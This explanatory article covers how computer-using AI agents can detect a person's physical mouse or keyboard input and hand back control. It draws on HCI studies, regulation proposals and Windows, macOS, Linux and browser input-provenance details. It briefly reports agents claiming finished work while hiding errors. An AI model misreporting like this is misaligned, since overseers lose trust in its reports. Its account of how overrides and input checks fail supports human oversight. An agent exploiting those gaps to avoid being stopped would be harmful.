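# How computer-using agents detect human input and yield control

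## What a physical override is and what it has to do

A computer-using agent is an AI system that operates a computer much as a person does, by looking at the screen and sending mouse and keyboard events. A physical override lets someone at the same machine take back control by touching the mouse or pressing a key, the way a driver switches off cruise control by pressing the brake. An override is harder to build on a desktop than in a car because the agent and the person use the same controls.

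For example, a bookkeeper might ask an agent to file forty PDF invoices from a download folder. For each one, the agent opens the file, reads the supplier, invoice number and amount, types them into a form in the firm's accounting program, submits the form, and drags the file into that supplier's folder. The bookkeeper steps away, comes back at invoice seventeen, and grabs the mouse. At that moment the agent is dragging a file with the left mouse button held down. It has already queued its next actions, which are to drop the file, click the first field of the form, and type the next supplier's name.

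### How the agent works

The agent consists of a model and a harness. The model is the AI, and it has no connection to the desktop. The harness is the ordinary software around the model, which takes screenshots, carries out the model's actions and can block them. OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use* describes the harness as "the hands on the keyboard and mouse".

The agent works in a repeated cycle called the agent loop. The harness takes a screenshot and sends it to the model along with the task. The model returns an action as structured text, such as the name "left_click" and a pair of coordinates measured in pixels from the top left corner of the screenshot. The harness turns that text into a real mouse click and sends back a new screenshot, which the model uses to generate its next action. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the corresponding guide for its Claude models, lists 17 actions,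 including typing, scrolling, dragging, holding down a key and zooming in on part of the screen. The model can also return several actions at once (a batch action), which the harness runs in order.

A click requested by the model is only a line of text until the harness acts on it. This makes an override possible, because the harness can block any action the model requests, and the model has no other way to control the mouse.

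In both guides, the loop ends when the model returns no more actions. Anthropic's sample code also caps the number of rounds, at ten by default, to keep a runaway loop from running up costs. Neither guide's loop checks whether a person has touched the mouse. The omission is understandable, since both companies advise developers to run the agent in an isolated virtual machine or container, where nobody else is using the pointer. The check matters when the agent shares its user's desktop, which is where the bookkeeper keeps her files and logins. A developer who wants a physical override there has to add one.

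OpenAI's guide does provide for handovers that the software starts. It tells developers to make the user take over for the last step of a password change, or when the browser shows a security warning. These handovers are predictable, so the software can stop at a convenient point, whereas a person who grabs the mouse gives no warning.

Agents in late 2026 can easily file invoices. In Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), an independent test of 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, Claude Opus 5.5 and two OpenAI models each scored 98 percent using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. Models lost points mostly by misreading the screen. In 349 of 400 finished attempts that lost points, the model reported the work as done and mentioned no shortcoming. An agent that entered a wrong amount in the accounting form would probably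 tell the bookkeeper that the job was complete.

Agents do less well on longer tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, leads the ranking for Agents' Last Exam V1.1, a benchmark of long professional workflows, in Snorkel AI's *Computer Use*, with a pass rate of 47.5 percent. Longer tasks also occupy the computer for long enough that its owner may come back and want to use it. OSWorld 2.0, another benchmark, has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for a model from September, gives a time of roughly 40 minutes per task on the part of that benchmark that runs offline, where the model meets an average of 72.6 percent of the checkpoints in each task.

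### One pointer and one keyboard focus

An ordinary desktop has one pointer and one keyboard focus, which is the window or field that receives typed input. An agent that works through the normal mouse and keyboard shares both with the person, so their actions can conflict. Some arrangements avoid this by letting the agent operate windows without using the person's pointer or focus.

Several of the actions listed in Anthropic's guide rely on nobody else touching the mouse or keyboard. The typing action specifies the text but not where to put it, so the text goes to whatever has keyboard focus. If the bookkeeper clicks into an email just before the agent types an invoice number, the number ends up in the email. Coordinates are optional for a click, and a click without them lands wherever the pointer is. The separate actions for pressing and releasing the mouse button never include coordinates,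 so an agent that uses them to drag an invoice has to move the pointer, press, move again and release. If the bookkeeper nudges the mouse just before the release, the invoice can end up in the wrong folder.

Giving coordinates does not fully solve this, because they refer to the most recent screenshot. If the bookkeeper moves the accounting window after the harness takes the screenshot, the model still clicks where the "Submit" button was. The click goes to whatever is there now, which could be the desktop background or another program's delete button.

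Sharing the mouse and keyboard with an agent also causes problems for the person. One of the agent's actions holds a key down for up to 300 seconds. If that key is Ctrl, the letters the bookkeeper types become commands, and in many programs a "w" closes the window she is typing in. If she takes the mouse while the agent is dragging a file, the file moves with her pointer.

A physical override is a rule, fixed beforehand, that the agent gives up the controls when the person wants them. Two people at one keyboard would settle this by talking, or one of them would sit back, but an agent that sees the screen only in occasional screenshots may not notice that anyone else is there, so it needs the rule.

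### Kinds of input and kinds of interrupt

Applying that rule requires distinguishing physical input from synthetic input. Physical input consists of the mouse, keyboard or touch events that a person causes through a device. Synthetic input consists of mouse or keyboard events that software creates, such as when a password manager types a login into a form or the harness carries out the agent's clicks. The pointer on the screen looks the same in either case. An override that reacted to every mouse movement would stop the agent the first time the agent moved the pointer.

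There are two ways to stop an agent. A soft interrupt is a stop request sent to the model as a message, such as "stop, that's the wrong folder" typed into the chat window. It works only if the model reads the message and follows it. A hard interrupt is a stop that the harness or the operating system enforces, and the model can't block or delay it. Ending a frozen program from the task manager works the same way, because the operating system can close the program without its cooperation.

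A soft interrupt can take effect late, and the model may misunderstand it. The model reads new messages only when the harness next calls it, so any actions it has already returned will run first unless the harness holds them back. The model then has to work out what the message means for the task. OpenAI acknowledges that its earlier models sometimes mistook "steering messages", the corrections that users send during a task, for a new goal and lost track of the original request. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra changes course when asked without dropping the broader task. That makes a soft interrupt more useful, but stopping still depends on the model reading the message and interpreting it correctly.

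The same announcement also describes a stop that comes from outside the model, as a hard interrupt must. OpenAI runs classifiers, which are separate programs that check the model's reasoning and actions and automatically halt activity that looks unauthorised. Software triggers this stop instead of a person.

Soft interrupts have one advantage over a jerk of the mouse: the user can explain what went wrong and what to do instead, as in "Wrong folder, use the one for 2026." A well-designed product might use both, with a hard stop first and a message afterwards.

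A physical override can be a hard interrupt, or it can depend on the model's response. For example, a harness could detect mouse movement, mention it in the next message, and let the model decide whether to continue. This would feel like an override to the user as long as the model stopped. But if touching the mouse is supposed to stop the agent regardless of what the model is doing, the harness or the operating system must stop it.

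### From the hand on the mouse to a stopped agent

An override has to detect the input, decide that it means "stop", halt the agent, give the person a usable desktop, and resume or end the task. A failure at any step can spoil the result, even if the other steps succeed.

When the bookkeeper grabs the mouse, software has to detect it even while the harness is sending its own mouse events. This requires input provenance, which is information about which device or program produced an event. The software also has to detect the input promptly. The harness in a simple agent loop spends much of each round waiting for the model's answer. If it checks for physical input only once per round, it can detect the bookkeeper's movement several seconds late, or after the file has reached its destination.

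Detection establishes only that a person moved the mouse, not why. Someone watching an agent file invoices may have spotted a mistake and want the agent to stop. She may also have moved the pointer off a number she was reading, or set her cup down on the mouse cable. A better sensor does not settle which of these happened, because it cannot measure her intent. A false alarm occurs when the agent yields though she did not mean to take control, and the filing then stalls until someone restarts it. If the agent carries on when she did mean to take control, that is a miss, and an invoice can go into the wrong folder while she is trying to intervene.

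To halt the agent, the harness has to drop the actions it has not yet carried out, here the click in the form and the typing of the supplier's name. If the model is composing an answer when the person intervenes, the harness also has to discard that answer once it arrives, or the agent will start up again a few seconds later. The useful measure is stop latency, the time from the person's input to the agent's last effect on the computer. It can be longer than the display suggests, because a product may show "Paused" at once and then type one more supplier's name.

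Even an instant halt can leave the bookkeeper worse off. If the harness freezes after pressing the mouse button but before releasing it, the operating system still registers the button as down, so her first movement drags invoice seventeen across the screen. Releasing the button isn't enough by itself, because that drops the file on whatever is under the pointer. Before she can use the computer, the harness has to bring the desktop to a safe state, in which nothing is left half done that could cause harm. Sometimes the agent has to do slightly more to reach that state, which conflicts with the goal of stopping it as fast as possible.

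Someone then has to decide what happens to the other twenty-three invoices. The bookkeeper may want to finish them herself, in which case the task ends. If she wants the agent to continue, she has to return control to it, which is called a handback, and the harness needs a way to detect that she has done so. If the mouse stops moving, she might be done, or she might be reading. The model's last screenshot is also from before she stepped in, and she may since have filed invoice seventeen by hand and closed the form. If the agent continues from the old screenshot, it could enter the same invoice again, and the firm could pay it twice.

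## When and why people take control from an agent

Researchers debated whether people or software should control a computer long before agents could move a mouse. Much of their work concerns mixed-initiative interfaces, in which either the person or the software can start, change or end a task. This work is relevant to how people override agents because the researchers studied what people want from software that acts for them, which mouse sensors can't measure.

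### Direct manipulation and delegation

In *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997), Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes debated whether people should operate software themselves or delegate tasks to it. Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, his term for interfaces in which people point at things on the screen, see the result at once and can reverse it. He wanted users to be able to predict what the computer would do, so that they would take responsibility for the outcome. Maes replied that computers had become too complex for people to do everything by hand. One of her group's agents sold second-hand goods, and its owner could tell it to ask $12 for a CD, accept no less than $9 and take up to two months to sell it.

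The two agreed on more than the title suggests. Maes said users should be able to hand over a task without ever feeling out of control, and must be able to bypass the agent. She also thought an agent needs a good ordinary interface beside it, because the agent and the user work with the same application.

An audience member asked about cockpits and medical systems, where mistakes can do serious harm. Maes said she had deliberately worked on problems where mistakes do little harm, such as recommending web pages. Shneiderman said that operators in cockpits and nuclear control rooms switch off automation when they can't tell what it will do, even if it might have helped them, and that in an emergency people can do only what they have rehearsed. If he is right, some people will grab the mouse before the agent has made any mistake, because they can't tell what it will do. Grabbing the mouse should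 also be easier in an emergency than finding a stop command in a menu, since people use the mouse all day.

### Starting, dismissing and correcting

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Microsoft researcher Horvitz tried to combine the two approaches. He listed twelve principles for software that has to guess what its user wants. The sixth, which matters most for an override, is that users need an efficient way to start and end the service themselves, because the software will sometimes guess wrong. The seventh is that designers should limit the disruption from wrong guesses, for example by letting an offer time out or giving users a natural gesture for rejecting it.

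Horvitz illustrated the principles with LookOut, an assistant for the Outlook email program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she wanted to see her calendar or schedule something. It used a text classifier trained on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to a calendar. LookOut did nothing if the probability was low, offered to help if it was in a middle range, and opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for her to edit and save if it was high. Horvitz derived the two cut-offs by weighing the harm of an unwanted action against the harm of a missed one. The user could also call on LookOut directly by clicking an icon that was always on the screen.

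Users could dismiss LookOut with almost no effort. In one mode, an animated character asked whether to make an appointment, and the user could answer "not now" or "go away", or close the email. If the user didn't respond, the character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

Horvitz chose to treat an ordinary action, closing an email, as a refusal, much as a physical override treats a mouse movement. But the consequences of a misreading differ. If LookOut wrongly took a closed email for a refusal, the user lost an offer of help and could click the icon instead. LookOut also left saving to the user, whereas an agent that files invoices presses "Submit" itself, so ignoring a real attempt to stop it can leave a wrong entry in the accounts.

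Twenty years later, *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) condensed 168 recommendations from research and industry into 18 guidelines, eight of which correspond to Horvitz's principles. An early draft had one guideline for starting, correcting and dismissing an AI service. The team split it into three so that designers could check each part separately. Dismissal means getting rid of an unwanted service, and correction means editing or repairing what it did. A bookkeeper who grabs the mouse may want to end the filing, or she may only want to fix one supplier's name and let the agent carry on.

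Forty-nine design practitioners then searched 20 popular products for examples of the guidelines. They found 313 cases where a product followed a guideline and 277 where it broke one. The products included music recommenders, web search and autocomplete, which are easy to dismiss. One practitioner praised an online shop because its recommendations were easy to scroll past. A computer-using agent, however, keeps clicking even if the user ignores it. Amershi and colleagues had also considered a guideline about telling users when to take control, but they found few examples of it in an earlier check of 13 products and merged it into a guideline about doing less when in doubt. Examples were probably scarce because AI products of the time rarely controlled anything a user might want to take back.

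### Shared and traded control

Engineers who work on aircraft and cars distinguish shared control from traded control. Inagaki (2003) explains the distinction in *Adaptive Automation*, drawing on the engineer Thomas Sheridan. In shared control, the person and the computer work on one function at the same time, as when a lane-keeping system adds some force to the driver's steering. In traded control, they take turns, and only one of them performs the function at any moment. For example, airline pilots usually navigate the aircraft themselves during take-off, often leave navigation to the automation while cruising, and may take part of it back for the descent.

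*Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020), a robotics paper, treats trading as the extreme case of blending. Blending uses a formula to set the weights of the person's and the robot's commands, while trading shifts all the weight from one to the other at once. Blending makes sense for a robot because two steering commands usually have a sensible average. Mouse clicks are harder to average because the point halfway between "Submit" and "Cancel" may be empty space or a third button.

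A desktop with a single pointer therefore suits traded control, and people may not lose much by using it. *Sharing but Not Caring* (2025) compared traded and shared control of a simulated telepresence robot, which a person drives remotely while seeing through its camera. In the traded version, the robot drove itself until the operator pressed a button to take over. The two methods led to similar outcomes.

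Another form of sharing, which Inagaki calls partitioning, divides the work into parts. For example, a driver steers while the car controls the speed. The bookkeeper could check supplier names in one window while the agent files invoices in another, as long as the agent doesn't need her pointer.

*When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (2026) studied people who shared a creative workspace with an agent as it worked. They tended to edit alongside the agent when that was easier than explaining what they wanted, and to give verbal directions when explaining was easier. They terminated the agent when they didn't know how to intervene or expected it to fail whatever they did. In such a workspace, a person who takes the mouse may want to do only part of the work, so a harness that stopped everything at each touch would get in the way.

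Trading control also requires a rule about who decides when it changes hands. Many designers hold that the human must keep final authority over the automation. Inagaki thinks this principle can't settle every case, and cites a Boeing 757 that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilots reacted immediately to a warning that they were about to hit the ground, but forgot to retract the speed brake they had extended earlier. According to Inagaki, a mechanism that retracted it automatically could have prevented the crash. This is a reason to let software correct an oversight after a person takes over, but not to let it refuse the takeover.

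### How people stepped in during 400 web tasks

In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded how people take control from an agent. Twenty people aged 20 to 30 each completed 20 web tasks with an agent. Ten tasks were the same for everyone, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and each participant made up the other ten. The resulting dataset of 400 tasks is called CowCorpus.

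*CowPilot* (Ou, Huq and colleagues, 2025) introduced a Chrome extension that runs the agent. The extension highlights the agent's next step on the web page, shows a short explanation and waits for up to five seconds. If the user does nothing, the agent takes the step. If she pauses or rejects the step, she can act on the page herself, and the extension records what she does until she presses "resume". The agent then receives a list of her actions and continues. This is level six on Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation, which Inagaki reproduces. At that level, the computer acts unless a person vetoes the action within a limited time.

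People can improve an agent's results considerably by stepping in. In an earlier trial by Ou and colleagues, the agent completed 48 percent of 27 web tasks alone, people completed 89 percent alone, and the two together completed 95 percent. People took 15.2 percent of the steps in the joint attempts. However, the users were three of the researchers, who presumably knew the agent's weaknesses better than most people.

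Guo and colleagues report that people took 21.63 percent of the actions on CowCorpus's standard tasks and 16.06 percent on its free-form ones. The exact share is uncertain, because the paper's totals of 2,748 agent steps and 1,476 human steps would make it 35 percent, but by either count people took less than half of the actions. On an average standard task, the person was active for only 24 of 117 seconds.

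Participants often stepped in to correct mistakes, such as when the agent clicked the wrong thing, acted too early, or repeated a useless action until someone stopped it. They also intervened over preferences, either because the agent ignored a stated requirement, such as shoes under $100, or because watching it made them realise they cared about something they hadn't mentioned, such as the brand of toothpaste. People also took over when the agent couldn't get past part of a website, for instance a dropdown menu or a captcha. Some stopped it as a precaution, especially if an earlier attempt had gone wrong and the next mistake might be impossible to undo.

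The agent used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so its trouble with dropdown menus is a poor guide to the agents of late 2026. People will probably need to intervene over preferences for longer, because even a very capable model can't learn which brand a user prefers from an instruction that doesn't mention one. People also change their minds. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) benchmarks web agents on tasks that users add to, revise or partly withdraw midway. In these cases, the user needs to interrupt the agent even though it has done nothing wrong.

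Guo and colleagues also measured how often each participant stepped in, how late in the task they did so, how much they then did, and whether the agent got control back. A clustering algorithm sorted the participants into four groups based on these measures.

| Style | How often they stepped in | When | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Seldom | Late | They usually kept control and finished the task |
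| Hands-on | Often | Fairly late | They alternated with the agent |
| Collaborative | Selectively | Earlier | They consistently gave control back |
| Hands-off | Rarely or never | – | The agent did most tasks from start to finish |

The researchers set the number of groups at four and had only 20 people to divide among them, so the styles may not hold for computer users in general. The difference between Takeover and Collaborative users still matters for an override. Both press the same pause button, but Takeover users want to finish alone and Collaborative users want the agent back shortly, so a single rule for resuming would annoy one group.

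### What a pause button can and can't show about a mouse

CowCorpus is good evidence of why people want control and how differently they use it, but much weaker evidence of how they would physically take over the mouse. The extension starts recording human actions only after the user pauses or rejects a step, so every intervention in the data is deliberate. The data therefore can't be used to estimate the false-alarm rate of a physical override.

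The participants also saw a highlighted preview of each step before it happened. Someone watching a desktop agent gets no such preview, and may reach for the mouse only after the agent has opened the wrong folder and begun to do damage. CowPilot's agent specifies which element of a web page to click, so moving the mouse shouldn't change where the click lands, as it can on a shared desktop. The study therefore can't show how people behave when an agent moves the pointer while they are using the mouse.

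CowCorpus may also understate how often people intervene. Participants could attempt each task up to three times and chose which attempt to submit, so interventions would be underrepresented if they preferred attempts that went smoothly. They also followed the agent from the start, whereas the bookkeeper left the room and came back at invoice seventeen. A study of physical overrides would have to record all mouse and keyboard input, including accidental touches, and ask people soon afterwards what they had intended.

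### Predicting when someone will step in

Guo and colleagues used CowCorpus to train models that predict, before each step, whether the user will intervene. A good predictor could spare people from watching everything the agent does. Reported accuracy rose by 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points (written as "percent" in the paper), and much of the gain came from predicting fewer interventions. Before training, Google's open model Gemma 27B predicted an intervention at almost nine steps in ten, and its predictions were correct for 23.9 percent of steps. After training, they were correct for 85.3 percent. A rule that never predicts an intervention also scores 85.3 percent, because users don't intervene at most steps.

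Users intervened at 37 of the 251 steps in the test data. The published rates imply that the trained Gemma model flagged 16 steps, eight of them correctly, so it missed 29 interventions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, without this training, caught as many as 21 but also flagged 74 steps at which nobody intervened. Newer models may well do better.

The researchers then built a predictor into PlowPilot, a version of the extension that asks for users' input only when it expects them to intervene. Four of the original participants and twelve new ones tried it. Their ratings across six questions averaged 36.8 percent higher than the earlier ratings for CowPilot. When asked whether they had finished faster than they would have without the agent, they gave an average of 5.25 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.05 for CowPilot.

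Guo and colleagues attribute the improvement solely to modelling interventions. Their comparison can't establish that, because PlowPilot also interrupts people less often, and people may simply have preferred fewer interruptions. Testing a version that interrupted people as often as PlowPilot, but at random moments, would have separated the two explanations.

A predictor of user intervention could still supplement a physical override. The agent could ask before a step where users often intervene. At such steps, the harness could run actions one at a time instead of in a batch, so there would be less to cancel if the user stepped in. It could also stop in response to smaller mouse movements.

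Even a much better predictor couldn't replace the override. The predictor works from the screen and the task history, and people have reasons for taking control that appear in neither. A bookkeeper may need her computer because a client has just phoned. The predictor can also make the same mistake as the agent. If both misread an amount on an invoice, neither will involve her, although she should step in. Once she has grabbed the mouse, her action is better evidence of what she wants than any earlier prediction. A safe design would let the predictor add pauses, but never cancel or delay a stop that the person has triggered.

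### Requests by the agent and interruptions by the person

Many products rely on the agent to ask for help. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, a computer-using agent can send a review request when it needs confirmation or missing information. The request arrives by email and can also appear in an activity panel. The task pauses until someone responds and stops if nobody does before the deadline. CowPilot is less cautious and carries out the step if nobody responds within five seconds.

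The weak point of an agent's requests for human help is that an AI model decides when to make them. Microsoft warns in its preview documentation that the model's behaviour is probabilistic, so it may not ask when a person would want it to pause, and it may ask when there is no need. Microsoft tells customers not to rely on the requests as a fail-safe. The model might also ask for sensitive information that the reviewer shouldn't provide, such as a password.

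A person can interrupt an agent that hasn't recognised its own mistake, but only if she is watching and notices the problem. The agent can also ask her to take over, but this tends to fail when it is confidently wrong, as models usually were when they erred in Artificial Analysis' office tests. A product that offers both methods has some protection when one fails, although neither helps if the agent makes a confident mistake while the user is away.

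According to *When Users Change Their Mind*, early research mostly treated people as helpers who responded when the agent asked. Later work gives them more initiative. *Calm Agent* (2026), for example, considers how users who are busy with something else while an agent works can return between its requests to check on the task or adjust it.

### Interruption and takeover as a subject for regulation

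Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, suggest that regulators could require controls of this kind, which they compare to laws requiring a one-click unsubscribe button in marketing emails. Requiring a visible control can oblige the developer to build the functions behind it. They examined 22 agent systems and identified six interface designs that regulators might require, including visible plans, editable memory and ways to transfer control.

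Feng and colleagues distinguish two ways to transfer control. In an interruption, the user pauses or stops the agent. In a takeover, the user also starts operating the task environment, as users of OpenAI's Operator could, or takes over particular steps of the agent's plan. Someone who grabs the mouse on a shared desktop is usually trying to do both.

Feng and colleagues consider these controls central to safety because users can take over without waiting for the agent to involve them. The controls work only if the agent halts cleanly and the system properly handles actions that are under way or have just finished. Feng and colleagues leave open whether the system should abort at once, complete the current step or offer a way to undo it.

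Feng and colleagues are also wary of relying on people to supervise. Some agents have a "watch mode", which requires the user to supervise them directly on sensitive sites such as a bank's. They compare it to Tesla's self-driving mode, in which drivers have to keep their hands on the wheel but may still stop paying attention. A bookkeeper who is reading her phone won't grab the mouse in time, however well the override works.

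Feng and colleagues advise regulators to begin with features that developers have little reason to build on their own. A stop button would rank low by that standard, since users want one and it makes the product easier to use. A physical override would rank higher, because the agent loops in OpenAI's and Anthropic's guides don't include one. Feng and colleagues also want regulation to prevent developers from removing useful controls for convenience or under market pressure.

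Third, they recommend that independent evaluators verify that a required control behaves as expected. Their own study couldn't do this because it identified designs by examining interfaces, and a screenshot of a stop button doesn't show how quickly the agent stops. To test a physical override, an evaluator would have to move the mouse while the agent was dragging a file or working through a batch of actions, then record everything the agent did afterwards.

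## Telling a person's input from the agent's own

To respond when the bookkeeper grabs the mouse, an override has to distinguish her input events from the harness's. The operating system handles each event on its way to the accounting program and often records where it came from, which the screen image doesn't show. How much of that record a harness can use depends on the platform and on where along that path it listens for events.

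### From the mouse to the accounting program

According to Apple's *CGEvent*, when the mouse moves on a Mac, the device driver creates a low-level event and puts it in the queue of the window server, the system program that distributes input. The window server converts the event to a standard format, annotates it and sends it to the intended program. Windows handles input in a broadly similar way.

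The agent's click joins this route partway along. On Windows, the harness can call SendInput, which inserts events into the same stream that the physical mouse and keyboard feed, according to Microsoft's *SendInput function (winuser.h)*. From there the click travels like one of the bookkeeper's, and the accounting program normally responds to both alike. This lets agents use ordinary software, but it also makes the application a poor place to check where a click came from. It is better to listen for input close to the device, before other programs have had a chance to change the event.

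Some software bypasses the input stream by sending messages straight to a window. Raymond Chen's *Simulating input via WM_CHAR messages may fake out the recipient* (Microsoft, 2011) discusses a test program that put characters into Notepad this way. A screen saver set to start after a minute still came on while the program was running, because the idle timer didn't register the characters. A listener on the input stream would miss them too, so it couldn't mistake them for a person's typing, but it also couldn't fully record what the agent does.

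### Windows

Windows labels synthetic events, which are those injected by a program. A program can check for these labels by installing a low-level hook, a function that Windows calls each time a mouse event is about to enter a program's queue. According to Microsoft's *MSLLHOOKSTRUCT structure (winuser.h)*, the event's record has one flag for input injected by any program and another for input injected by a program with a lower integrity level, which is Windows' ranking of how far it trusts a program. Keyboard events also have an injected flag, according to Microsoft's *KBDLLHOOKSTRUCT structure (winuser.h)*.

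The flag shows that software made the event but not which software, because the record has no field for the sending program. The harness can identify its own events by putting a number in a spare field of the record as a tag. An open-source input library documented in pkg.go.dev's *makc* (2026) does this, and its listener marks each matching event as "own". However, the library's default choice for sending input on Windows is a function that rejects tags on the Windows 11 builds its developer tested, so a developer who wants tags there has to choose SendInput explicitly. Tags prevent accidental confusion, but another program could still deliberately copy one.

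Timestamps are less reliable than tags because the sender supplies them. Microsoft's *When you synthesize input with SendInput, you are also synthesizing the timestamp* (2012) describes a customer who set timestamps 500 milliseconds apart for the steps of a simulated drag and was surprised that the pointer jumped immediately. A listener should therefore record each event's arrival time using its own clock.

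Hooks can also fail without warning. If a hook responds too slowly, Windows 7 and later versions remove it, and Microsoft's *LowLevelMouseProc function* states that the application has no way to find out. Since a 2017 update to Windows 10, a program can't extend the time limit beyond one second. Microsoft's *Global hooks getting lost on Windows 7* describes a case from 2010, when the limit was 300 milliseconds. A customer's program lost its mouse and keyboard hooks when the processor was busy, and the customer had to restart the program to get them back. An agent that processes screenshots on the bookkeeper's computer could keep the processor just as busy, and its override would then stop working while the screen looked normal.

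Microsoft recommends that a hook run in its own thread, pass the work to another thread and return immediately. For most purposes, it recommends using Raw Input instead. This interface can report events even to a program in the background, according to Microsoft's *WM_INPUT message*. Raw Input also supplies a handle identifying the device behind an event, so a harness could recognise the bookkeeper's own mouse.

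An event without a device handle can still come from a person. Microsoft notes that the handle can be zero for a precision touchpad, the type built into many laptops. Wallby (2024), a user of Microsoft's question forum, found handles for two external mice and a built-in keyboard but none for the built-in touchpad. A harness that ignored events with a zero handle could therefore ignore someone using a laptop's touchpad to stop the agent. Microsoft's description of the handle doesn't specify its value for injected events, so developers have to test this themselves or use the hook's flag alongside Raw Input.

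An idle timer does not distinguish a person's input from the agent's. Windows has a function that returns the time of the last input, which a harness could use to check whether anyone has touched the computer recently. Microsoft explains that the reported time can run backwards, partly because events from SendInput supply their own times. Synthetic events therefore count as input, so an agent that clicks every few seconds makes the computer look occupied.

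The harness could compare the timer with the time of its own last action. If the latest input is more recent, something else caused it. This detects the bookkeeper moving the mouse while the model is choosing its next action, but misses her input if the agent clicks just afterwards, because that click resets the timer. The timer also covers only one login session. Microsoft (2026) describes a customer whose background service tried to get the last input time for every signed-in user. The function always reported no input since the computer started, because it was checking the service's own session.

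Chen points out that the window manager in Windows tracks whether input came from hardware or from SendInput, and that a system setting controls whether synthetic input postpones the screen saver. The idle timer doesn't report the input's source.

### macOS

A Mac program can listen for input with an event tap, a function that receives events at a chosen point on their route. Apple's *CGEventTapLocation* lists three such points: where events from the hardware system enter the window server, where hardware and remote-control events enter a login session, and where the system has annotated events for delivery to an application.

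Programs can insert events even at the point nearest the hardware, so a tap placed there to detect a person's input still has to inspect each event. macOS provides more to inspect than a Windows hook does. Apple's *CGEventField* lists fields for the process ID of the program that sent the event, the process it is going to, and 64 bits of data chosen by the sender. With the sender's process ID, the number the system gives each running program, the harness can recognise its own events and also tell a password manager's from a dictation program's. Apple's *CGEventSourceSetUserData* describes how to put the same tag on all events from one source.

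Each event also refers to a source state, a table in which macOS records which keys and buttons are down. According to Apple's *CGEventSourceStateID*, there is one table for hardware and one that combines everything in the login session, and a program such as a remote-control tool can have a private one. A program that sends an event chooses which table it refers to, so the state ID doesn't prove that hardware produced the event. Apple directs ordinary programs to the combined table and certain drivers to the hardware one, and the state ID is good evidence if every program follows that advice.

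The tables also offer a better idle timer than the Windows one. Apple's *CGEventSource* lists a function that returns the time since the last event from a given source, so a harness can measure idle time from hardware events alone. The same page suggests that a program reacting to an event should reuse that event's source for any new events it creates, to mark them as related. A utility that remaps mouse buttons might do this, and the bookkeeper's press would then arrive as an event made by software, although she caused it.

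Another difficulty is that macOS can suppress local hardware events for a period after each synthetic event, as Apple's *CGSetLocalEventsSuppressionInterval(_:)* describes. The period lasts 0.25 seconds by default, and a program can set it anywhere from zero to ten seconds. If an agent typed ten characters a second under that default, each keystroke would restart the period before it ended, and the person's input could be blocked until the agent finished typing.

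Whether this happens depends on how the harness sends its events. Apple no longer recommends that function, and its replacement applies to one event source at a time. Cornaby (2023), in *Mac games and cursor warping weirdness*, quotes Apple as saying that the replacement does not suppress hardware events by default, but found that the pointer still stuck for 0.25 seconds after a program moved it. Apple's *CGEventSuppressionState* adds that macOS may suppress some local events during a drag, and the agent is dragging when the bookkeeper takes the mouse.

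In 2004 a developer reported that his on-screen keyboard lost the second click of a fast double-click because the first click had made it send a synthetic keystroke. Budd (2004) suggested on an Apple mailing list that the cause was event suppression, in which the system can ignore hardware input for a short interval after a synthetic event. Apple's description of the interval doesn't specify whether an event tap near the hardware still receives the suppressed events. A developer should set the interval to zero and then test whether a person can override the agent by moving a real mouse while it types and drags.

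Event taps can fail too, but macOS usually reports the failure. Apple's *CGEventType* includes notices that the system has disabled a tap because of a timeout or user input, and a program can also check whether its tap is still enabled. On another Apple mailing list, Cheeseman advises developers to check every incoming event for the timeout notice and switch the tap back on immediately.

Lost permission is harder to notice. In *macOS application hangs if accessibility changed while using CGEventTap*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a programmer reports getting no notification after removing an application from the list of permitted programs. The function that checks for permission kept returning "true", and the mouse was blocked. The accepted answer was to test whether a new event tap can be created. For an override, testing the listener is therefore safer than relying on the system's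 permission check.

### Linux

The Linux kernel gives each input device its own file through an interface called evdev. A companion interface, uinput, lets a program create a virtual mouse or keyboard, which also gets its own file. The makc library uses uinput to send events and evdev to listen for them. A harness that creates a virtual mouse can easily identify that mouse's file and treat the other mice as potentially the bookkeeper's. Other automation programs can create virtual devices too, so a separate file doesn't prove that the mouse is physical.

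Many Linux desktops have used the X11 display system, where programs send synthetic input through an extension called XTEST. The display server attributes these events to a special XTEST pointer and keyboard. The events start inside the display server and never appear in the device files, so a program reading those files receives the person's input but not the agent's.

Newer desktops use Wayland, which doesn't let ordinary programs listen to input meant for other programs. Only the compositor, the program that draws the screen and distributes input, receives all of it. A library called libei gives programs a separate connection for sending emulated input to the compositor, which can then distinguish it from physical input and can cut the connection. The compositor would therefore be a good place to let a person's input override the agent's. However, only some automation tools support libei.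 In May 2026, the documentation for the makc library still listed libei as future work, and makc couldn't move the pointer to a given position on Wayland.

A harness that can't rely on the compositor has to read the device files directly. This requires special permission, since a program that can read the keyboard's file can also record passwords. To detect that someone has pressed a key, the harness needs only the time and the device. It can discard which key it was, unless the override depends on a particular one.

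### "Trusted" clicks in a browser

Web pages can check whether a click is "trusted", which means that the browser generated the event rather than a script on the page. This check doesn't reliably distinguish a person's clicks from an agent's, because an agent's clicks are also trusted if they reach the browser through the operating system or if automation software sends them through the browser's debugging interface.

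Browsers run further checks, for instance before letting a page open a new window or go full screen. Bonacci (2026), in *Inside macOS window internals*, found that Chrome dropped some synthetic clicks because they lacked details that normally accompany a physical click. Bonacci's software eventually produced clicks that Chrome accepted as following a trusted gesture, although nobody had touched the mouse. Such checks are useful against badly behaved web pages, but they can't establish that a person acted, because they show only that an event has the expected form and history.

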